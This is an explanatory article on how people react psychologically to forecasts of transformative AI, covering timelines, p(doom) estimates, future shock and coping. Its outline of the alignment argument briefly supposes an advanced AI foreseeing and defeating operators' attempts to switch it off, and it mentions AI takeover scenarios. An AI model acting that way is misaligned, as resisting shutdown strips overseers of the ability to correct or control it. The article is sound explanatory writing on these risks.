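# Psychological reactions to arguments about transformative AI: future shock, fear for one's children and how people cope

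## The arguments people react to and the people who react

Some people who come to believe that artificial intelligence (AI) may transform or end human life within their own lifetimes report fear, disorientation, grief and dread for their children. Others who hear the same arguments feel excited or feel very little. Psychologists have studied for decades how people live with the threat of nuclear war and, more recently, climate change. The writing on reactions to AI is newer, and much of it is essays by the people affected.

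People react to the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for good or ill. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that goes far beyond the best people at that work. A person's "timelines" are their estimate of how many years remain until such AI exists, and "short" timelines are usually about ten years or less.

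### The argument in outline

The argument starts from the pace of AI progress. Companies have improved AI systems by training them with more computing power and better methods, and no known law of nature limits machines to human ability. If the improvement continues, AI will at some point match people at most mental work, including designing AI. AI systems could then do much of the research needed to build their successors, so progress might speed up again. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

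The next step in the argument is that people might be unable to control an advanced AI system. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They adjust a system repeatedly until its outputs score well, but it may still behave in ways they did not intend once conditions change. Getting AI systems to pursue the aims people want is known as the alignment problem. Operators can notice the fault in a badly aligned system and switch it off while it is weaker than they are. They might fail if the system plans better than they do and can foresee the attempt, and they might not get a second try.

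An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future. "P(doom)" is the informal name for the probability a person gives to AI causing such a catastrophe. Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026) recounts how the leaders of the main American AI companies joined hundreds of researchers and others in the field in signing a 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

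The AI abilities that could cause a catastrophe could also bring great abundance if people keep control. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hopes that AI will prevent or cure nearly all diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan. *The Personal Implications of AGI Realism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a writer born in 2004, repeats these hopes. There are also futures between these extremes, in which people survive but wars, lost occupations or new concentrations of power upend their lives. The writer thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive within their own lifetime, and concludes that no view of the coming decades is "tame". Even readers who expect things to go well may therefore expect to lose the lives they had planned.

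People who reject the conclusion reject different steps of the argument. Some doubt that present methods lead to AGI. Others accept that they do but doubt that runaway progress would follow, or expect smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a large one.

### Why "within my lifetime" no longer sounds like science fiction

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of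 the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 2047.

The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians gives a fairer, though rough, estimate of about a 40% chance by 2050. Even so, a child born in 2026 will turn 24 that year, and a parent now aged 35 will be 59.

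On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859, bears on how often prime numbers occur, and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day. Almost nobody had expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

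The news divided people in familiar ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) told a general audience that some people wondered whether advanced superintelligence had begun. Williams also gives the opposite reading, that skill at mathematics may not carry over to much else, and that the same models might solve its hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

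Repeated surprises in the same direction are harder to dismiss as evidence about AI timelines than a single surprise. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) documents such a pattern by comparing 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public expected much slower progress than occurred. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the highest rank was about 2054. Todd also underestimated progress in mathematics, forecasting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had already reached 94% that September. Most forecasters were right about the economy, where they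 expected little effect on employment or national output by now, and Todd finds little. People who follow AI news every day can therefore feel that everything is about to change while seeing little change where they live.

### How far the estimates differ

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whose timelines are among the shortest of any well-known forecasters, now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire staff of human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the technology down. Their main reason for moving their forecasts earlier was an autumn 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, largely because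 AI was helping with the work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, endorsed METR's findings but still thinks this goes too far. METR measured a speed-up in AI research. Going from there to superiority in every field might depend on things that faster AI research does not supply, such as data from other kinds of work, and the METR report contains no evidence either way about that step. People who believe that automated AI research leads quickly to everything else will take METR's estimate as a sign that superintelligence is close, while those who expect a bottleneck can accept the same number and keep their plans for 2035.

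Opinion also moves quickly in both directions, so anyone whose mood depends on AI forecasts has had an unsteady two years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the group behind the 2027 forecast, who moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In November 2026, a round-up by Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There’s No Time*, recorded many people shortening their timelines and a sizeable group of skeptics who had not. It also covers the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. Two months earlier, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, had quoted Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

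Some of the spread in forecasts comes from how the questions are worded. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, researchers' median dates for the full automation of labour and for machines able to do most human jobs about as well as a typical person differed by more than 69 years, though the two questions sound alike to a layman. The review also warns that people who go into AI research may be more hopeful about the field than others would be.

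Estimates of p(doom) scatter even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from well-known names:

| Person | Stated p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% |

Some of these people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include a future in which humans live on without power over their own affairs. Their numbers are personal judgements that no one can check against a track record of past extinctions. Panel estimates for a more precisely defined event are well below the gloomier figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The estimate was 2% if AI progress up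 to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

A layperson who looks for the expert view will find support for nearly any level of alarm, so two people can both defer to experts in good faith and still have very different emotional reactions.

### Who writes about their reactions, and who does not

Most first-person accounts come from a few places. Two are online forums that share many readers. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, many of whom have chosen AI risk as a cause. Accounts also come from campaign groups. The best known is PauseAI, whose volunteers press governments to halt development of the most powerful systems. Newspapers interview worried parents, students and engineers, and therapists and clinics see some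 of the people who seek help.

The forums also contain posts that give advice on coping. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) gathered dozens of them into a guide, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, and expanded it in 2023. The guide says that there is no single right way to respond, warns that these conversations can worsen existing mental health conditions, and advises anyone in crisis to see a professional. It includes posts by people working through despair and one by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who says that most people "freak out" when they first think seriously about the problem and that some, including Wentworth, feel drawn to the challenge.

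Wentworth's "most people" is an impression, and impressions from these places need care because far more people encounter the argument than write about it. In September 2026 The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a US poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of this. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Neither figure measures how people feel, since someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity without being distressed by it.

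People who publish essays about their dread of AI are a small and unusual group. Many have followed AI for years, some work in the field, and most enjoy writing. People who read the arguments and were unmoved have little reason to post. Journalists look for vivid cases, and clinicians see only those who ask for treatment. This probably makes distress look more common and more intense than it is. But some distressed people may stay quiet because they fear ridicule or are too unwell to write, which would have the opposite effect. First-person accounts are good evidence that a reaction exists and of what it is like, but not of how many people have it.

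### Words for distress

In everyday speech, people confuse fear, anxiety, worry, grief and clinical disorders. Fear is the response to a definite threat that is present or close. Anxiety is tense anticipation of a threat that is uncertain, distant or hard to identify. Worry is the thinking part of anxiety, a series of "what if" thoughts that keep returning to a problem without resolving it. Grief is the response to a loss, and anticipatory grief is grief for a loss that a person expects. A clinical disorder is a lasting pattern of symptoms that causes serious distress or interferes with work, relationships or daily life, and that a clinician can diagnose using published criteria.

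Researchers also use "AI anxiety" for any fear or stress about AI, from losing a job to human extinction. It is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Because the term is so broad, a high score on an AI anxiety questionnaire may reflect worries unrelated to extinction.

### Three kinds of coping

The standard terms for what people do about such feelings come from the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman. Their book *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984) describes coping as the effort, in thought or action, to manage demands that a person judges to strain or exceed their resources. People make this judgement first, often without noticing, by asking whether anything they care about is at stake and whether they can do anything about it. The effort that follows counts as coping whether or not it works.

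Lazarus and Folkman distinguished problem-focused coping, which aims at the threat, from emotion-focused coping, which aims at the feelings it causes. A woman who hears that the factory where she works may close next year might update her CV, ask about vacancies elsewhere and start to save, which is problem-focused. She might also go running, talk to her sister and stop reading the staff group chat at night, which is emotion-focused. Folkman later added meaning-focused coping, after studying men who cared for partners with AIDS and reported good moments amid great distress. This kind of coping changes what a threat means in someone's life. The factory worker might decide that what she valued in the job was looking after her family and her workmates, and that she can keep doing both even if the factory closes.

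One act can serve several purposes. A man who joins PauseAI may hope to change policy, feel less alone at the meetings, and come to see himself as someone who tried.

Lazarus and Folkman expected problem-focused coping to help most when people can change their situation, and emotion-focused coping when they cannot. Later studies gave this idea mixed support, but it explains why AI is an awkward case, since a single reader has almost no influence over whether a catastrophe happens but a fair amount over their own work, savings, vote and free time. Much of the disagreement about how to cope is about how to divide attention between the possible catastrophe and these more controllable parts of life.

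## Future shock: distress at the pace and strangeness of change

People can find the arrival of advanced AI disturbing without expecting it to kill anyone. The world may seem to change faster than they can adjust, or a forecast may describe a future so strange that they cannot picture themselves in it. This reaction is usually called future shock.

The American journalist Alvin Toffler made the term "future shock" famous through a 1965 article in the magazine *Horizon* and his book *Future Shock* (1970), which sold more than six million copies in five years. The book defines it as the "shattering stress and disorientation" that comes from too much change in too short a time. Toffler said he had coined the term, but Ted Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* traces it to a 1963 talk by the educators Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman, who used it to mean a social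 paralysis caused by rapid technological change.

Toffler modelled future shock on culture shock. A visitor to a foreign country may not know whether a price is fixed or whether "yes" means yes, and working out such things all day is tiring and confusing. Future shock, he wrote, happens to people in their own society when a new culture arrives on top of the old one. He thought it was worse than culture shock because people who experience it, unlike travellers, cannot go back to the society they knew.

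### Toffler's mechanism

In Toffler's theory, everyone has an "adaptive range", a band of novelty within which they function well. With too little novelty their performance drops, and with too much their ability to cope breaks down. The speed of change matters regardless of its direction, so a rapid run of welcome changes can also push a person past the upper limit.

Toffler first described how change affects the body. When something unexpected happens, the brain compares it with stored patterns. If nothing matches, the pupils widen, the muscles tense and the heart rate changes, a reaction psychologists call the orientation response. New ideas can trigger it, as can sights and sounds, and Toffler thought the strain was especially great when a fact contradicted a person's whole view of the world. If the pressure lasts, the pituitary and adrenal glands release hormones that keep the body ready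 for action. Toffler called this longer response the adaptive reaction and thought that just anticipating a change could start it.

One of Toffler's examples was an experiment by Lennart Levi, a stress researcher in Stockholm, who showed four films to young office workers on successive nights. Their output of stress hormones fell during a travelogue and rose during a war film, a thriller and a comedy. Toffler concluded that every kind of excitement strains the body and that repeated strain wears it out.

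The mind has limits too. People in unfamiliar surroundings are worse at predicting the results of their actions, so they need more information and must think through decisions they would normally make by habit. A commuter boards the 8:05 train without a thought but has to think hard about whether to change jobs. Toffler argued that if most of the day's decisions become that demanding, people grow confused, then anxious and irritable, and finally apathetic. He saw the same signs in exhausted Second World War soldiers, tornado survivors and travellers with culture shock.

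These comparisons are weaker evidence than Toffler wanted. The soldiers were in danger of death and the tornado survivors had lost homes and relatives, so their collapse may have had little to do with novelty. Toffler conceded that researchers had less direct data on too much stimulation than on too little. He offered the theory as a "first approximation" but also called future shock "a real sickness". Psychiatrists have never adopted it as a diagnosis. A futurist writing in APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) thought people were more adaptable and resilient than Toffler had forecast, but granted that the point could be argued either way.

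### Does change itself make people ill?

Toffler's most promising numbers came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who published a scale of 43 life events in 1967. They had asked about 400 people to rate how much readjustment each event would take compared with marriage. In the list that the publisher Macmillan reprints, the death of a spouse counts for 100 points, divorce for 73, marriage for 50 and Christmas for 12.

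People using the scale add up the points for everything that happened to them in the past year. Someone who marries (50), changes to a different line of work (36), takes out a mortgage (31), moves house (20) and goes on holiday (13) scores 150. Someone who divorces (73) and loses their job (47) scores 120. A year of welcome changes can therefore score higher than a year of painful ones, which fits Toffler's view that change itself did the damage.

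Higher scores do go with more illness, but the link is weak. Rahe and two colleagues tested it on about 2,500 US Navy sailors, comparing their scores for the months before a voyage with their medical records over the next six months. The correlation, published in 1970, was 0.118, so the scores accounted for between 1% and 2% of the differences in illness. Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening reviewed the wider research for the journal *Science* in 1976 and found correlations usually below 0.30, or less than 9% of the differences. Even this small effect may arise partly because illness raises the scores. "Change in sleeping habits" is on the list, for instance, and sleeping badly can be an early symptom of an illness.

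A 1975 study by Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer is stronger evidence against Toffler. They separated desirable life events from undesirable ones and found that distress rose with the undesirable events but hardly at all with the desirable ones. If they were right, the amount of change in a person's life matters much less than whether the changes are bad. A worker would then have good reason to worry about the health effects of losing a job to AI, but not about those of AI changing the job in ways they like.

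Popular versions of the scale still give far more precise predictions than this research supports. A training handout from Utah Valley University gives anyone who scores 300 or more about an 80% chance of illness in the near future.

The scale also cannot measure shock at a forecast, because it only counts events that have already happened. Someone who reads that superintelligence may be three years away, but whose life has not yet changed, scores zero.

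### Lived change, new tools and ideas about the future

A freelance translator might be distressed because her clients have spent two years cutting her rates and sending her machine translations to correct. She is reacting to change she has already lived through, which is the kind Toffler mostly wrote about.

Suppose her agency also makes her use software that records her speed and rearranges its menus every month. The strain of using new tools is called technostress, a term the psychologist Craig Brod popularised in a 1984 book about office computers. Then one evening she reads that machines may do all intellectual work within a decade, and she lies awake, shocked by an idea about the future although nothing in her own life has changed that day.

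One person can experience all this in a single week, but the remedies have little in common. Training or better software may relieve technostress but won't make superintelligence less frightening. A new career might restore the translator's income without making the forecast any easier to bear. Studies of technostress at work and total scores for AI anxiety are therefore poor evidence about how people react to arguments about transformative AI.

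### Yudkowsky's shock levels

The best-known attempt to rank ideas by how much they shock people is *Future Shock Levels*, a web page Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1999. He then belonged to a small online circle of transhumanists, who want technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. The ranking has five levels, SL0 to SL4.

| Level | What the person takes in stride | Whom Yudkowsky had in mind |
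|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people, including journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to 100, the newest technology in the magazines | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, copying a mind into a computer, travel between galaxies | Transhumanists |
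| SL4 | The singularity, minds vastly greater than human ones, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians and almost nobody else |

The singularity is the point at which AI smarter than people starts to change the world in ways nobody can predict. Singularitarians are people who want to bring it about.

Yudkowsky's examples are now dated. He placed human-level AI two levels above the newest technology covered in magazines, but newspapers now print forecasts of when it will arrive. Someone with no special interest in the future may be comfortable in 2026 with ideas that would have alarmed a similar person in 1999.

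In *Memetics: The 10 Suggestions*, Yudkowsky (2000) told fellow transhumanists to give an audience enough future shock to feel but not enough to make it run away. He advised going no more than about one shock level above the listener. A person who still worries about virtual reality could hear about medical immortality, but nanotechnology might frighten them even if they believed every word. Yudkowsky had no data on how much shock is too much. When the novelist Damien Broderick wrote that most readers smirk and turn the page at blunt statements of such ideas, Yudkowsky asked whether it took one shock level or two to cause that reaction, and left the question open.

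Readers soon began to use the scale for other purposes. One member of a transhumanist mailing list suggested that New Age believers must score high on it, since they too hold exotic ideas. Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that he had meant the scale to measure what people can take in stride, regardless of what they know about, but that almost everyone seemed to use it to measure what fascinates people. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, told its readers that they had probably found their level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones flaky. It also warned that it was not endorsing any level as correct.

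Many people treat the higher levels as more correct. This is understandable because the numbers go up, the scale's inventor was at the top, and people in his circle used "shock" as a compliment. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) praised another mailing list, at its best, for "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock".

The LessWrong post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* accepts that higher shock levels are more correct and tries to explain why people's levels mostly rise as they learn more. This is puzzling because rational forecasters should not be able to predict that their own estimates will rise. If they could, they would raise them at once. The post's explanation is that people picture only the single most likely future.

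A novice might give building objects atom by atom, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion a 20% chance each of arriving within a century. An expert might give them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%, in that order. Each set of figures adds up to 80%, so both people expect 0.8 new technologies on average. But the novice thinks each one is unlikely and pictures a future with none of them, while the expert pictures a future with the first and so seems to be at a higher shock level.

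Commenters on the post gave a simpler answer, that the levels describe feelings while the puzzle is about beliefs. Someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can predict that they will be less afraid by the end, even though they will have learned nothing new about the drop. Another commenter pointed out that "more correct" depends on who is judging. Alice, at SL4, thinks Bob becomes more correct as he moves towards her level, and Bob, at SL0, thinks the same of Alice as she moves towards his.

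Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) calls the inference that shocking people makes you right one of the most annoying of all non sequiturs. It also argues that change can shock people without harming them. Yudkowsky supposes that if Benjamin Franklin visited the early 21st century, he would probably agree that life had improved and would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened.

### One forecast, two listeners

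Suppose two friends hear a forecast that AI will take over all AI research by 2028 and that minds far beyond any human's will run most of the economy by 2035. Anna is at SL1. She is a software engineer who likes new gadgets and uses AI at work. Joe is at SL4 and has read about the singularity since he was fifteen. Both give the forecast a 30% chance.

Joe asks what the forecaster assumed about the supply of computer chips and carries on with his meal. Anna sleeps badly for a week. Her mortgage and her son's piano lessons seem to belong to a world that is about to end, and she cannot imagine what would replace it.

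We can't tell from their reactions who is right, or even who thinks the forecast more likely. If Anna gave it a 10% chance and Joe gave it 80%, she might still be the one who lay awake. After another year of reading about the subject she would probably be calmer, even if she learned nothing new about when superintelligence will arrive. It would be a mistake for Joe to put her alarm down to ignorance, or for Anna to assume from his composure that he doesn't believe what he says.

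Joe's composure about strange ideas need not extend to the threat of death, because the scale ranks ideas by how strange they are and death is familiar. A person at SL0 understands what it would mean for AI to kill their family, and a person at SL4 can dread it just as much. Yudkowsky, who is at the top of his own scale, is among the most pessimistic of the well-known forecasters. Grief at losing an ordinary life is a separate reaction, since Joe could find the new world easy to imagine and still miss the old one.

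### Why life still feels normal

Toffler expected millions of psychologically normal people to collide with the future before 2000. They later got personal computers, the internet and smartphones, and most of them coped. The writer Venkatesh Rao tried to explain how in *Welcome to the Future Nauseous* (2012), a post on his blog Ribbonfarm.

Rao thinks that people live in a "manufactured normalcy field", a sense of an unchanging present that habit, product design and commerce help maintain. A new technology enters ordinary life once people can understand it as a version of something they already know. An airline passenger travels at 500 miles an hour, but strict limits on how steeply the plane climbs and turns keep the passenger from feeling anything an ancestor could not have felt on a fast boat. People understood the web as a set of documents and Facebook as a school yearbook with everyone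 in it. The few people who experience flight as something new are mostly specialists, such as fighter pilots, and passengers in an emergency.

Rao acknowledges that Toffler saw greater mobility would change people's idea of home, but criticises him for imagining the change in unfamiliar terms such as modular housing. The change came as Airbnb, which people understood as bed and breakfast. On this view, a great deal of technical change can bring very little novelty to daily life.

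Rao's argument challenges Toffler's prediction of mass breakdown more than Toffler's account of what causes it. Toffler said people break down when novelty exceeds their limit, and Rao offers a reason why most people never reach that limit. Rao shares some of Toffler's fears, though. He concedes that people feel the anxiety of accelerating change even when they don't feel its strangeness, and he thinks the sense of normality fails a couple of times in every lifetime. His essay ends with a warning of "future nausea", in which most of the world's people live on the edge of madness.

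His theory is also hard to test because it can explain both calm, as a sense of normality that is holding, and anxiety, as one that is stretching. Rao admits that people cannot easily tell anxiety about the future from being upset that their boss shouted at them. This also makes cases of future shock hard to count.

The idea is still useful for understanding reactions to AI. A chatbot uses the same kind of text box people already use to message friends, and they can ask it for recipes every day without feeling that anything odd has happened. A forecast of superintelligence has no such familiar form, which may be why someone can be comfortable using a chatbot but badly shaken by an essay about where the technology leads.

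### Disorientation at the speed of AI

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave one of the most detailed recent accounts of this distress in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026, which he later published in his newsletter (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). He built the lecture around a graph that combines AI models' scores on more than 40 tests. Other people see lines going up, he said, but he feels "a sense of vertigo" because he knows something of what lies behind them. He told the audience that he was struggling to get his mind right about living through the singularity. Other writers on AI also describe vertigo, which they explain with the image of a glass bridge.

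Part of Clark's disorientation came from changes at work. He went on paternity leave in November 2025 and returned in late February to find that Anthropic had released a new model and that some colleagues no longer wrote any code, instead giving the work to the model and checking the results. He says that the way people work there now changes radically every three or four months, and that some change roles several times a year. His experience resembles the culture shock in one's own society that Toffler described, but it happened over a single winter.

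The rest of Clark's unease is about what comes next. He expects AI systems to be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028, and he challenged his listeners to tell him how the world stays normal after that. Rao might reply that people will find familiar names for whatever arrives. Clark already does this when he calls the AI systems that work for him "virtual employees".

Clark also describes his delight when an AI system read a few hundred papers and drew 20 graphs of the kind that used to take him weeks. In the same lecture, he says that he talked to an AI in May 2025 about his stress over the stakes of the technology, and that he went back to therapy that August after an AI persuaded him to. He does not say that worry about AI was the reason for the therapy.

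Clark's lecture shows that a well-informed person can feel disoriented and thrilled by the same events, but few people have jobs that AI changes every few months. He was speaking in public, so he chose what to reveal. His company also gains when people believe AI is advancing fast, although he told the audience that a coordinated worldwide slowdown would probably be good.

In 2026, Elon University in North Carolina asked experts how people might embrace, resist or struggle with AI and what would make them resilient. Hundreds replied, and their essays fill most of a 378-page report. *The Ultimate Team-Up*, the chapter on people and AI working together, includes contributions from the futurist John Smart, David Vivancos and others. Smart opens his essay by telling readers who feel overwhelmed by the speed of AI that they are not alone. He describes the "psychological shock" of realising that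 humans are no longer the smartest or fastest-improving beings on Earth, and says that most people are at least slightly daunted, if not terrified. Vivancos warns that people who hesitate over whether to accept AI will lose their chance to influence how it happens.

Smart describes other people's feelings, but he reports no distress of his own and cites no survey to support "most". The question mentioned struggle, resilience and coping strategies, which encouraged essays about people in difficulty, and the respondents were not a random sample of experts. Still, the canvass shows that some people who study technology for a living consider future shock a real problem.

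For people who do feel overwhelmed, Smart recommends using AI in small, regular doses, so that they grow stronger under mild stress. This resembles the month of standing at the edge of a cliff, and it may well work for someone who finds the tools or the ideas unfamiliar. But Clark has spent about ten years reading AI research papers and writing short stories for his newsletter about their implications, and the graph still gives him vertigo.

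## Believing a risk without feeling it

Clark gets vertigo from looking at a graph, but many other people accept that AI might kill everyone and feel almost nothing about it for years, until something makes it seem real. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described this gap between belief and feeling in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* and argued that people can partly correct for it.

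### Ten years from argument to fear

Carlsmith first heard about the risk from AI at a picnic in 2013. He laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. Books and conversations persuaded him to take it seriously, and in 2017 he went to work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. But the danger still felt abstract. He pictured charred cities when he thought of nuclear war, and hazmat suits and body bags when he thought of pandemics, but AI made him think of nano-bots, which he wasn't good at imagining. Someone in the institute's kitchen suggested "whirling knives" when he asked late one night how to picture an AI killing people.

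He met some people who were frightened or depressed, and many who were convinced intellectually but still felt that life would go on as normal. At the time he thought this might be a reason to doubt the argument. If people say they believe in a danger but don't feel or act as if they do, perhaps they have unconsciously noticed a flaw in the argument.

Then he tried the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. He had expected language models to improve fast, but part of him was still surprised when they did. In April 2023 he read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters in a simulated village organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he lived in a simulation himself. A friend had told him months earlier such experiments were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. Although he had been one of the people predicting very perceptive AI, he also had a nightmare in which one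 was launched and he thought "it's just like they said".

Carlsmith became less willing to trust his lack of fear. He compared himself to a recruit who agrees the trenches will be horrible but marches off cheerfully, and to a patient who has always known he will die but is stunned when a doctor tells him he has months to live.

### The argument from future worry

His argument runs as follows.

1. A consistent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, each weighted by how likely they think it is.
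2. AI will probably become far more capable than it is now.
3. Face to face with such AI, the person would think catastrophe much more likely than they do today.
4. Their judgement then will be better informed than their judgement now.
5. So they should already think catastrophe more likely.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she will put the risk of catastrophe at 20% after meeting much more powerful AI. Even if her estimate falls to zero otherwise, the average is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%, so she is inconsistent if she says 5% today. To keep her 5%, she must think there is at most a 25% chance that she will ever reach 20%, because 0.25 × 20% = 5%. In general, nobody should see more than a 1/x chance that their probability will ever be x times what it is now. Likewise, a pessimist who gives humanity a 1% chance of survival should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising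 that estimate to 10%.

Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, which was years away when he wrote. He imagines someone who is 80% sure it will be "scary smart". While the model is still far off, this person thinks it would raise the risk of doom only a little if it were that smart, but they would be much more alarmed once they encountered it.

| | Risk if GPT-6 is scary smart (80% likely) | Risk if it isn't (20% likely) | Overall risk today |
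|---|---|---|---|
| Judged from a distance | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Judged as they would up close | 50% | 10% | 42% |

The gap between 18% and 42% is the alarm this person could have predicted and left out.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI exists. When he imagined billions of machines that surpass people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared". He soon more than doubled his estimate.

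The rule does allow some predictable increases in worry. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream saying so. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. In the same way, someone who expects AGI but thinks it will probably turn out safe can expect to grow slightly more worried as it approaches, but can't expect their estimate of the risk to jump to 50%.

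The weakest premise is that the later judgement will be the better one. A man with a phobia of flying knows he will feel sure the plane is going to crash once he boards. He shouldn't raise his estimate of the risk beforehand, because he knows fear will distort his judgement. Carlsmith accepts this and says that whether to defer to one's future self is a judgement call. He trusts his future self on AI because that self will have seen more, and he says he would also defer to a future self who looked at AGI and felt calmer.

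One reader of the essay objected that gut feelings don't follow the rules of probability, and that people can't get evidence from their future selves, so only the reasons available now matter. That seems right to me about where evidence comes from, but imagining a future reaction can still help people notice reasons they already have and are ignoring.

Carlsmith himself warns against taking the arithmetic too literally, since nobody has a full list of their possible future opinions. Someone who finds that an old estimate was far too low should just say "oops" and change it.

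The argument is also about belief, which, as with Anna and Joe, doesn't determine how much a person feels. The woman in the example could consistently keep her estimate at 10% and still start to sleep badly once she meets powerful AI. Her future fear matters to the argument only if it would change her estimate. Carlsmith adds that making a catastrophe vivid isn't always good for people, and how much they ought to feel is a separate question.

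### What makes the risk feel real

A parent in the effective altruism movement, who fears mainly for their young son, collected friends' reactions to short AI timelines. One friend had understood the risk for years but did not feel it until seeing a strong reaction from someone in a similar family situation. Another felt low for a couple of months after AI advanced faster than expected. The parent cried when reading *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of how AI might take over.

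One of the friends compared his situation to walking across a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but sometimes he looks down and vertigo overwhelms him. He is cheerful by nature, so he finds these moments more disorienting and stressful than harrowing. This suggests that the feeling can come and go while the belief stays the same.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential AI researchers, had a slower version of this experience. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a book on the danger before its publication in 2019. He understood the argument but had not taken in emotionally what it meant for him, and he kept "looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, then grew more and more impressed. Time's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his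 reaction as "visceral" and says he needed all winter and much of the spring to begin to adjust.

Bengio's case differs from Carlsmith's because Bengio's beliefs changed along with his feelings. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but in 2023 he was 90% confident that it would take 5 to 20 years. Much of his new fear was therefore a response to new information.

Another member of the effective altruism community found that vivid details made the danger feel less real, and could feel it only by picturing a sort of digital asteroid. This person was devastated for several months, then deliberately read less about AGI until it began to seem unreal again. Fortune reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, thinks the best way to understand the risk emotionally is to imagine raising a tiger cub that may one day be able to kill you. Yet in a June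 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that he could see the threat intellectually but had not come to terms with it emotionally.

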